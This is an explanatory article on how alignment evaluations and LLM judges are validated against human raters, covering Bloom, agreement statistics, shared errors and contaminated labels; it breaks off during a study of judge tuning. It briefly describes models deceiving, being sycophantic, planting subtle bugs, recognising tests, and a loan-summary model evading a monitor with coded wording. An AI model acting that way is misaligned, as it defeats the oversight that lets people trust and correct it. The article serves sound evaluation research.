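# The Criterion Problem: Validating Alignment Evaluations Against Expert Judgment

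## How alignment evaluations are checked against experts

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as intended, for example whether it deceives the people it works for, flatters them or sabotages their tasks. Researchers usually defend such a test by showing that its scores agree with human experts' ratings. But experts overlook things, read instructions differently and disagree with one another, and there is seldom a better measure to check their ratings against. Psychologists who built hiring tests faced this difficulty long before language models existed. They called it the criterion problem, because a criterion is the measure used to validate another measure.

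The term "alignment evaluation" was in use by 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, reserves the term for tests of whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm, as distinct from tests of what it can do. Alignment evaluations have since expanded to milder faults. Researchers use Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, to stage conversations that test whether a model deceives, encourages users' delusions or is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users at the expense of accuracy. Such tools produce far more text than a research team can read, so researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that rates the outputs or transcripts of another AI system, to do the scoring. People review the transcripts that the judge scores as most worrying.

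### Why there is no answer key

Most misbehaviour can't be scored with an answer key, like a maths test, or with automatic checks, like some programming tasks. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labelling a transcript as strategic deception requires claims about what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and the transcript may not settle either. One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries could read the same whether the model planned to conceal something or had only acquired a reflex,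 which is what Smith and colleagues would expect from such narrow training.

They also note that a model that lies while playing a deceitful character may just be following instructions, and that a prompt can change what a model takes to be true, so that an apparent lie is closer to an honest mistake. They conclude that the field lacks examples of strategic deception that anyone can label with confidence.

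Some behaviours are easier to evaluate. Smith and colleagues accept that sycophancy can be identified from what a model does, without any theory of its motives. A reader can see, for example, that a model criticises a business plan and then drops the criticism because the user mentions credentials. Someone still has to decide how much backing down counts as sycophancy, and that decision is also a human rating.

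### Bloom and its forty transcripts

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic published in December 2025, illustrates how alignment evaluations are usually validated. It measures one behaviour at a time. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had integrated Bloom with Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. To use Bloom, a researcher writes a description of the behaviour. One AI agent expands the description, a second invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, and a third runs them with the model under test, simulating the user and any software. An LLM judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Anthropic released these rates for 16 models and four behaviours, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the only judge.

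Nobody knows how often the 16 models really behave in these ways, and Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, name this lack of ground truth as a key challenge in interpreting their numbers. Besides running a test on models with planted faults, they compared judges' scores with human labels. They chose 40 transcripts from across the range of scores, covering 12 behaviours, and labelled by hand whether the behaviour was present in each. They had 11 candidate judges score the same transcripts and computed how well each judge agreed with the labels.

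Agreement can mean several things. Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters both of them when one verdict is common: if 95 of 100 transcripts are clean, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect expert 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement P_e that the raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict:

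κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

The judge that passes everything has a kappa of zero. Correcting for chance agreement can also make a large difference in practice. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), a study of how well language models apply the shipping rules for hazardous cargo, two experts rated the quality of an LLM judge's explanations. They agreed 66% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 61% agreement, so kappa was 0.12.

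For graded scores, researchers often prefer a rank correlation. Spearman's coefficient, which Gupta and colleagues used, replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the two raters put the cases in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means reversed order. On Anthropic's shorter page about Bloom, Claude Opus 4.1 has the highest coefficient, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.70. GPT-5 reached 0.47, and the weakest candidate, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.23.

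The 0.86 is a rank correlation, so it measures how similarly the judge and the labellers ordered the transcripts, not how close their scores were. A judge that scored every transcript two points lower than the labellers would have a perfect Spearman coefficient of 1, but every human 8 would become a 6 and drop below the threshold, and the elicitation rate could fall sharply. Gupta and colleagues recognised that the ends of the scale matter most here. They sorted the scores into low, medium and high and found that Opus 4.1 and the labellers agreed best at the two extremes. In the few cases where one side scored low and the other high, they found no systematic error and attributed the differences to jargon-heavy transcripts and differing readings of borderline behaviour.

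With only 40 cases, the correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.93, and choosing the best of 11 candidates tends to inflate the winner's correlation slightly. The 40 transcripts also cover 12 behaviours, so there are only three or four for each, too few to validate the judge separately on behaviours such as blackmail and flattery.

Gupta and colleagues did the labelling themselves. They name no outside experts and don't report how closely two labellers agreed. They had repeatedly rewritten the judge's instructions after reading transcripts for its mistakes, but they finished before labelling the 40 test transcripts, which kept them from tuning the judge to the test. Still, their own idea of each behaviour shaped both the instructions and the labels. They also think Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 probably did best partly because they had adjusted the prompts in response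 to those two models' failures, so GPT-5's 0.47 may partly reflect how badly the prompt suits GPT-5.

### The same procedure elsewhere

Using more raters solves some of these problems. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) built a benchmark of 904 scenarios, some of them generated with Bloom, and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. To check the judge, they used its scores to pick 50 scenarios: 12 clear passes, 8 clear failures and 30 borderline cases. Fifty paid participants who specialised in AI rated these, with five ratings per scenario. The participants agreed fairly well with one another (0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles many raters and graded scales). The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the human scores, and the judge and the participants put 70% of the scenarios in the same category of pass, borderline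 or fail. Petrova and Burden concluded that the judge was well calibrated.

Petrova and Burden also asked the raters and the judge for reasons, which few validations do. Each scenario came with a list of specific failings, and the raters and the judge marked the ones they saw. The overlap between the judge's marks and those of the majority of raters was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure is probably unstable because the sample had so few clear failures, and Petrova and Burden suggest that vague criteria or the rating interface could explain the low overlap. But if the result holds up, the raters and the judge often give a transcript the same score for different faults, which the headline correlation cannot show.

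*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes alignment with human judgments as the typical evidence that an LLM judge is valid, measured as correlation with ratings, agreement with preferences between two answers, or agreement with pooled labels. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, object that the field adopted this standard without asking what the human ratings measure. They compared how three papers had used SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The original annotators scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. The later papers had LLM judges score summaries singly or in pairs, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and only one of the three gave its judge the original definition of fluency. The reported correlations therefore compare human annotators and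 LLM judges who were answering somewhat different questions.

Agreement among LLM judges is even weaker evidence, because raters can agree and all be wrong. It bears on reliability, which is how far repeated ratings, or ratings by different raters, agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but the judges shared a scoring pattern that differed from the humans'. In Bloom's data, Opus 4.1's scores correlate at 0.85 with those of Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same family, about as closely as they do with the hand labels.

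RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran a broader comparison on material that experts had already graded. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of instructing a language model to grade open-ended work, using five models and four benchmarks: 235 school essays, 48 answers on specialised biology, logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 responses from HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. They measured the average distance from the expert grade as a share of the scale. The simplest method, a single prompt containing the rubric, the scale and the response, did best overall. With this method, GPT-4.1's average distance on HarmBench was within 10%, compared with 35% for Prometheus, an older model trained specially for grading. The researchers also ran a small pilot with three human non-experts per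 task, in which GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as they did. It came closer to the expert grades than they did by 3 percentage points on the essays and 1.5 points on the biology answers, though the biology lead could have been chance.

This is useful evidence for choosing a cheap substitute for expert graders, but as evidence of accuracy it is only as good as the experts' grades. Dev and colleagues treated those grades as the ground truth, though they warn that human graders make mistakes and suspect that wrong labels may be one reason the benchmarks can no longer show improvement. When the model was right and the experts were wrong, the disagreement counted as the model's error. For HarmBench, three people had marked each response 0 or 1, and Dev and colleagues added up the marks and interpreted the middle totals as partial compliance. But a total of 2 can also occur when a response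 complied fully and one of the three people misread it.

### The measure behind the measure

Personnel psychology has terms for what is going wrong in these cases. In 1949, the psychologist Robert L. Thorndike used "ultimate criterion" to mean the "complete final goal" of a given kind of hiring or training, according to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991). For a hiring test, that would be everything a person does in the job for as long as they hold it. Nobody can score all of that, so employers use training grades or supervisors' ratings instead.

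The ultimate criterion for an alignment evaluation would be how the system behaves in all the situations it will meet in use, including those where it thinks it is unobserved. Hand labels on simulated conversations fall far short of this, because they check only Bloom's judge, the last of its four stages, and not the scenarios. Gupta and colleagues report that newer Claude models often recognise that they are being tested. Even if the judge scored all those transcripts correctly, the elicitation rate would still be a poor guide to how the models behave in ordinary use.

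The distance between a test and its criterion also affects how to interpret the correlation between them. Psychologists call this correlation a validity coefficient, and the National Research Council treats 0.40 as an unremarkable value for a test of job applicants. Bloom's 0.86 is not directly comparable, because an aptitude test and a later measure of job performance are separate observations of a person. Bloom's figure is more like the agreement between two supervisors rating the same afternoon's work, since its judge and its labellers read the same transcript and scored it for the same behaviour.

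A criterion can fall short of the ultimate one in two main ways. Criterion contamination means the criterion reflects something it should not. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the American society of industrial psychologists, gives the standard example of a supervisor who learns an employee's test score before rating the employee's work. *Criteria of Vocational Success*, a handbook chapter from the 1920s, already advised raters to work without knowledge of the tests, and held that the reliability of a criterion matters as much as that of a test. In alignment work, writing style could contaminate the criterion if raters score flattery in measured, professional prose as less sycophantic than the same flattery with exclamation marks. Criterion deficiency means the criterion leaves out part of what it should measure. Ratings of sabotage are deficient if the raters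 can spot a deleted file but cannot follow the code well enough to notice a subtle bug that the model planted.

Neither fault necessarily lowers the validity coefficient. The National Research Council notes that contamination does the most harm when the irrelevant factor also correlates with the test. If polished prose sways both the LLM judge and the raters, their scores move together and the coefficient rises.

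The Council calls the lack of an adequate criterion the most fundamental problem in this kind of research. Researchers can check a test against a criterion, but, as the psychologist Linda Gottfredson put it in a companion volume, there is generally no ultimate standard for validating the criterion measures themselves. For example, someone who doubts Opus 4.1's scores can check them against the 40 hand labels. If they doubt the labels too, they can ask more people to read the transcripts, but this only adds more labels with the same problem. Philosophers use a similar name, the "problem of the criterion", for the wider puzzle of how anyone can justify any knowledge if they need a test to recognise knowledge and need knowledge to trust the test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces this puzzle to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus.

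## How shared errors raise agreement and hide inaccuracy

Asking more experts helps when their mistakes differ from the judge's, but if they make the same mistakes as the judge, agreement can rise while both become less accurate.

Suppose every transcript has a true score T for how badly the model behaved, which nobody can observe. An LLM judge gives the transcript a score J and an expert gives it a score E. Private noise affects only one of them, as when the expert skims a paragraph. A shared error S moves both scores the same way on the same transcript. For instance, both raters may be too lenient whenever the model apologises. So

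J = T + S + the judge's noise

E = T + S + the expert's noise

Let T have a variance of 1, S a variance of s, and each rater's noise a variance of 0.25, and let all of these be unrelated to one another. Each rater's scores then have a variance of 1.25 + s. The two raters have T and S in common, so their covariance is 1 + s. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives the correlation between them:

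r(J,E) = (1 + s) / (1.25 + s)

The judge and the truth have only T in common, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is

r(J,T) = 1 / √(1.25 + s)

A validation study reports the agreement, r(J,E), but researchers want to know the accuracy, r(J,T). As s grows, agreement approaches 1 and accuracy approaches 0. The table also covers the case where the judge and the expert have unrelated errors, each with variance s. Their covariance is then only 1, and agreement is 1 / (1.25 + s).

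| Variance of the error (s) | Judge's accuracy | Agreement if the error is shared | Agreement if the errors are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

When the raters' errors are separate, researchers can tell from the falling correlation that something is wrong. They can also estimate accuracy from agreement, because agreement is then the product of the two raters' accuracies. If both are equally accurate, accuracy is the square root of agreement, and √0.44 gives the correct 0.67. When the raters share an error of the same size, agreement is 0.89 and the same calculation gives 0.94, although the true accuracy is still 0.67.

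Bloom's correlation of 0.86 with its hand labels is therefore compatible with very different accuracies. If we treat it as an ordinary correlation and assume that the judge and the labellers are equally accurate, the judge's accuracy is 0.93 if their errors are unrelated, 0.85 if their errors correlate at 0.5, and 0.55 if they correlate at 0.8. The 40 transcripts can't show which of these is right, because estimating the correlation between errors requires knowing the true scores.

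Clearer instructions and larger panels of experts reduce private noise but leave the shared error, S, unchanged. If s were 1 and there were no private noise, the judge and the experts would agree perfectly, but their accuracy would be 0.71.

### A thousand transcripts

Suppose an expert and a judge give yes-or-no labels to 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which show misbehaviour. Each flags 60 of those 100 and none of the other 900. The judge's true sensitivity, the share of real cases that it flags, is 60%. But the researchers don't know there are 100 real cases, so they treat the expert's 60 flags as the full list and count how many of those the judge also flagged.

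If the judge's misses are unrelated to the expert's, the judge will catch about 36 of the expert's 60 cases, so its measured sensitivity will be about 60%, which is correct. Statisticians call this condition conditional independence, which means that among cases with the same true status, one rater's errors don't help predict the other's. The comparison is still unfair to the judge in one respect, because the judge flags 24 real cases that the expert missed, and these count as false alarms.

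If the judge misses the same 40 cases as the expert, its measured sensitivity is 100% and its measured false alarm rate is zero. Both put the model's rate of misbehavior at 6%, and the validation study supports that figure, although the real rate is 10%.

A perfect judge would flag all 100 cases. It would disagree with the expert on 40 of them, and the researchers would count those as false alarms.

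| Judge | Real cases caught | Measured sensitivity | Measured false alarms | Agreement with expert | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses unrelated to the expert's | 60 | 60% | 24 | 95.2% | 0.57 |
| Misses identical to the expert's | 60 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Perfect | 100 | 100% | 40 | 96% | 0.73 |

Anyone choosing a judge by agreement would pick the one that misses 40 cases over the one that misses none. Correcting for chance with kappa doesn't fix this.

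Identical misses are an extreme case, but raters can share many of their misses without sharing any bias. Suppose 50 of the 100 cases are obvious and both raters always catch them. The other 50 are subtle, and each rater catches 10 of these by luck, so each still catches 60. On average, only two of the subtle catches coincide, which gives the raters 52 catches in common. The judge's measured sensitivity is then 52/60, or 87%, which overestimates its true sensitivity of 60% because both raters find the same transcripts hard.

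### Which errors in the criterion mislead

Personnel psychologists recognised long ago that some faults in a criterion do more harm than others. In *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) complained that their profession insisted on validating tests but had given little systematic thought to constructing criteria. They distinguished criterion bias that is correlated with the predictor (the measure under validation, such as a hiring test or an LLM judge) from bias that is not. Gottfredson (1991) explains in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* that only predictor-correlated bias distorts an organisation's choice of predictors and the weight it gives each one.

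A warehouse might want to know whether an arithmetic test or a vocabulary test better predicts good work, using supervisors' ratings as the criterion. The supervisors overrate the day shift because they see more of it. If shift is unrelated to either test score, this bias shrinks both tests' correlations with the ratings by the same proportion, and the better test still has the higher correlation. But if the supervisors also overrate articulate workers, the vocabulary test partly predicts their favouritism, and it may correlate more strongly with the ratings even if arithmetic matters more for the work.

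A predictor's covariance with a biased criterion is the sum of its covariance with the truth and its covariance with the bias. When the covariance with the bias is zero for every predictor, each predictor's correlation with the criterion is its accuracy multiplied by the same constant, the criterion's own accuracy. Ranking predictors by that correlation therefore gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

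In the earlier model, an expert whose S has variance 1 has an accuracy of 0.67. A good judge, with an accuracy of 0.89 and no S, correlates with this expert at 0.89 × 0.67, or 0.60. A worse judge, with an accuracy of 0.67 and errors independent of the expert's, correlates at 0.44. These correlations rank the two judges correctly but understate the accuracy of both. A third judge, also with an accuracy of 0.67, shares the expert's S and correlates with the expert at 0.89, which is higher than the good judge's 0.60 and the 0.67 that a perfect judge would reach.

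The same logic applies to the comparison of 11 candidate judges for Bloom. Mistakes in the hand labels that were unrelated to the candidates would not have favoured any of them, except by chance in so small a sample. But any mistake that Claude Opus 4.1 shared with the labellers would have counted in its favour.

Uncorrelated bias does no harm when researchers are choosing between measures, but it still distorts absolute figures, such as the share of transcripts that show sabotage. Gottfredson also points out that researchers can seldom tell whether a criterion's biases correlate with their predictors, or whether it has any substantial biases at all. There is particular reason to suspect correlated bias with LLM judges, because the judge and the expert usually read the same transcript and can both be misled by it. Language models also learn largely from human writing, so they may share human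 biases.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, simulated a bias shared by people and a model. They had developed a statistical test of whether an LLM can replace a human annotator, based on whether the swap lowers agreement. For each simulated item, they set the right label and preselected one wrong label. They also controlled how often the simulated people and model made errors. When a biased annotator made an error, it picked the preselected wrong label half the time and otherwise picked a label at random.

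Models that were more accurate than the people passed the test in practically every run (a rate of 1.00) when they shared the people's bias. When only the people had the bias, the pass rate fell to 0.91. Two older tests showed similar drops, one from 0.98 to 0.90 and the other from 0.97 to 0.91. The unbiased models passed less often because they did not repeat the people's mistakes. They were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the biased models, because a random draw sometimes gives the right label.

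However, models less accurate than the people passed the new test in 2% of runs, whether or not they had the shared bias. But the simulated bias was mild. It affected which wrong label an annotator chose, but annotators still made errors on different items. In the example of the thousand transcripts, the misses fall on the same transcripts. Omar and colleagues accept that shared errors limit every test that uses human annotations as its reference. Their simulation shows what such errors can do but gives no evidence of how common they are.

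### Errors that models share with one another

There is far more evidence about errors that language models share with each other. The clearest comes from questions with an answer key, which let researchers identify errors without relying on ratings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

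Models also share errors on specialised material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

To measure such overlap, researchers have to allow for the fact that two accurate models agree often just because both are right. A measure called error consistency, k, does this with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. The observed agreement is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong, and the chance agreement, c_exp, is the share that unrelated errors would produce, given the two accuracies a₁ and a₂:

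c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

For the 100 misbehaving transcripts above, where the judge and the expert each catch 60%, c_exp is 0.52. If their misses are unrelated, k is 0, and if they are identical, k is 1. In the version with obvious and subtle cases, they are both right on 52 and both wrong on 32, so k is 0.67. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each option.

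They then tested whether LLM judges favour models that make similar mistakes. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers, and the researchers measured each model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real quality, since good models resemble good judges, but a relation remained for every judge after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

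Kim and colleagues found the same distortion when they used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own, which inflated the scores of weaker models. It also marked better models' correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong, just as the perfect judge appears to raise false alarms when it is scored against the imperfect expert.

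These results are from 2025 and cover models that are now old, but newer judges have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with reference answers. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56 on average, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been with unrelated errors. A standard formula converts such a correlation ρ into the number of independent judges that n judges are worth:

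n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three strong judges together gave as much independent information as 1.4 independent judges. Weaker open-weight models made quite different mistakes from frontier models, with an average error correlation of 0.07, so a panel of 6 frontier judges and 5 weak ones gave more independent information, equivalent to 3.8 judges. But the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone, so judges whose errors differ are useful only if they are also accurate enough.

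Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar result with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By the same formula, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

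Judges that are built differently can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. All of them applied written grading criteria to material that people had already rated, such as essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. On the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts gave the same wrong answer as Jev, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

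The result matters for a common way of saving money, which is to have a cheap judge handle the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones to an expensive judge. This arrangement can beat the expensive judge alone only if the cheap one is right on some cases that the expensive one gets wrong. With these inexpensive LLM judges as the second stage, it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. The Decider may resemble the LLM judges partly because it is a fine-tuned language model and its makers used an OpenAI model to label some of its training data.

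Together, these studies are good evidence against treating a second LLM judge, or a panel of LLM judges, as an independent check on the first. They provide little evidence about whether LLM judges share errors with experts.

### Errors that models share with people

Models could share many errors that no expert would make. Validation against experts works well for these errors because they show up as disagreement. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from different cultures, two LLM judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. They both accepted 9% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. The researchers could see this leniency because the people did not share it. Conversely, a judge could repeat its experts' mistakes while other models make different ones.

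Much of the research on correlated errors could not have detected errors that judges share with people. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong when it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and Rao and Callison-Burch also defined errors against human ratings. Under these definitions, a judge's verdict counts as correct when it repeats a mistake that most of the annotators made. When several judges depart from the human label together, their verdicts all count as wrong, even if the label is the mistake. The labels may be wrong for some of Jev's confident errors, since 62 of the 72 that came from datasets with several raters per item were on items where the raters had disagreed. The multiple-choice studies avoid this problem by using an answer key, but they compare models only with each other and include no human answers to the same questions.

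*CulturalRiddles* offers some evidence that people and LLM judges struggle with the same cases. Its two human scorers disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of the cases where the two LLM judges disagreed, but in only about 3% of the cases where the judges agreed. This pattern resembles the example with obvious and subtle transcripts, in which shared difficulty alone raised the measured sensitivity from 60% to 87%. It doesn't show that the people and the judges reached the same wrong verdicts.

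Kohli's data suggest a weaker link. If the judges erred together mainly on items that people also find hard, human disagreement about an item should explain most of the panel's shortfall. It explained 7% in the main analysis, and at most about a third on any of three datasets when he divided the items more finely by difficulty. Difficulty for people therefore did not account for most of what these models had in common. He also applied the formula for independent votes to human annotators and got 5.8 votes on the main dataset, against 2.2 for the models. But he used the annotators' own majority as the truth, so errors that most of them made did not count, which probably makes people look more independent than they are.

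On one task where accuracy could be checked independently, agreement and accuracy went together. Omar and colleagues applied their agreement test to a set of small photographs with known labels, which human annotators identified correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine model set-ups that were at least as accurate as the annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But the annotators made few errors that a model could share. Experts are likely to make more errors on much harder work, such as spotting a subtle bug that a model planted on purpose.

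Measuring shared errors directly would require the judge's verdict, the expert's verdict and a reliable answer from another source for the same cases. Researchers could then calculate error consistency between the judge and the expert, as they do for two models. Without that other source, they often have someone re-examine the cases where the model and the annotators disagree. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 cases in which GPT-4o or o3-mini had differed from the annotators. In many of them the annotators were wrong, and in a few both sides were wrong and a third answer was right. Counting the annotators' mistakes in the models' favour would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. The researchers did not claim that figure because they had not checked the cases where the models and the annotators agreed, and some of those agreements could be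 shared mistakes.

In the example where the judge and the expert miss the same cases, there are no disagreements to review. The 40 missed cases are among the 940 transcripts that both passed. A random sample of 100 of those transcripts would contain about four missed cases, and a second expert with the same blind spots as the first would pass them too.

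## When expert labels depend on the metric they are meant to check

Experts and an LLM judge can make the same errors because the same transcript misleads both. Researchers can also cause shared errors by letting the judge and the labels meant to check it influence each other. This happens when raters see the judge's verdict or use AI help, and when researchers tune the judge on the labels that later test it or rewrite the rubric until the judge can follow it. Each of these practices contaminates the criterion and tends to raise agreement whether or not the judge is accurate.

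US federal guidelines on hiring tests have a rule against the simplest form of this dependence. Employers should make sure that test scores "do not enter into any judgments of employee adequacy" that serve as the criterion (eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, as of June 2026).

### Showing raters the judge's verdict

*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with human raters before and after the raters saw its verdicts. In the benchmark, one language model questions another over several turns about a stereotype, and a judge, GPT-4o mini, decides whether each reply is biased. Three authors labelled 125 replies using only the written guidelines. Their majority label matched the judge's on 79% of them, with a kappa of 0.31.

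Each annotator then reviewed the replies where they had disagreed with the judge. They saw the judge's label and reasoning, and decided whether the label was acceptable. After this round, agreement was 97% and kappa was 0.91. In a set of 125 replies, that means disagreements fell from about 26 to about 4.

This round could only raise agreement, because annotators never revisited a reply on which they already agreed with the judge. Even if they had tossed a coin for every reply they revisited, agreement would have risen to between 90% and 95%. The majority would have changed to match the judge three times out of four where two of the three annotators had differed from it, and half the time where all three had. The annotators also answered an easier question than before, since a label can be acceptable without being the one they would have chosen.

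Hida and colleagues base their case for the judge on the first round. They report the second round in an appendix to help understand ambiguous cases, and warn that it "should not be interpreted as an independent agreement measure".

Some of the reversals may have been corrections. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, annotators saw a model's labels only after making their own first judgment. The model had caught several clues the annotators had missed, such as an Italian remark, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested the speaker was vegetarian. But a recheck like the one in *DyMT-ESB* can't separate corrections from deference. To tell them apart, researchers could show annotators an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict on some replies and count how often they accept it.

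A preregistered experiment gives a better idea of how strongly suggestions influence people. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations. Some workers had no help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The main set had 200 excerpts about COVID-19 in New York and 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it.

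The workers without help applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With the suggestions on screen, workers applied 81–87% of them, depending on the display. The suggestions therefore led workers to apply roughly 70–80% of the GPT-4 labels that the unaided workers had left out.

Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of labels to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels that a model finds with the share of its own labels that are correct, was 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the assisted workers' labels. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen its suggestions instead of GPT-4's. Assistance also made the workers seem more reliable. The share of labels that all five workers applied rose from 8% to 38% when the display highlighted GPT-4's labels. Someone who judged quality by agreement among raters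 would therefore have preferred the contaminated labels.

Nobody knows which set of labels was more accurate, and the suggestions may have drawn attention to things the unaided workers missed. But even if the assisted labels were better, they could not independently check the model that had suggested them. The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, so Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist suggestions more. The annotators in *DyMT-ESB* had designed the benchmark themselves and still came to accept most of the judge's labels, though without a comparison group it is hard to say how much of that was due to anchoring, the pull of an answer one has already seen.

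### Raters who use AI help

As AI systems take on harder work, raters may need AI help to judge it, and the form of the help matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid raters to check the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker gave them help in ten forms. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right on 60.5%, while the majority verdict of unaided raters was right on 71.3%.

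When raters saw the AI fact-checker's label, confidence and explanation, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where it was right and no worse where it was wrong. Combining the AI's verdicts on the sentences where its confidence was high with these raters' verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse.

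*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) offers similar evidence. People checking AI-generated answers relied on them more when a language model explained them, and were worse at detecting errors. When shown retrieved passages, they relied on the answers less and tended to be too sceptical.

These experiments concern the accuracy of human ratings, and some AI help is worth having for that purpose. A validation study also needs the raters' errors to be independent of the judge's. If the judge's search tool misses the document that refutes a claim, and raters use the same tool, both may accept the claim. Giving raters evidence without verdicts, and getting it from a different system than the judge, is safer but only a partial solution, because models share many errors. Raters may also use AI without the researchers' knowledge. If a rater working from home pastes a transcript into a chatbot, the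 researchers will still report the label as human.

### Fitting the judge to its own test

Even when raters work without any AI, the comparison can be unfair if researchers adjust the judge to match the raters' labels and then report how well it matches those same labels. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, a study of whether models turn data into text less faithfully when the data contradict what the models have learned. They rated 540 outputs from 1 to 5 without seeing the judge's scores, then repeatedly revised the instructions for the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, to bring its scores closer to theirs. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.56 on these outputs and 0.35 on 108 outputs kept out of the tuning.

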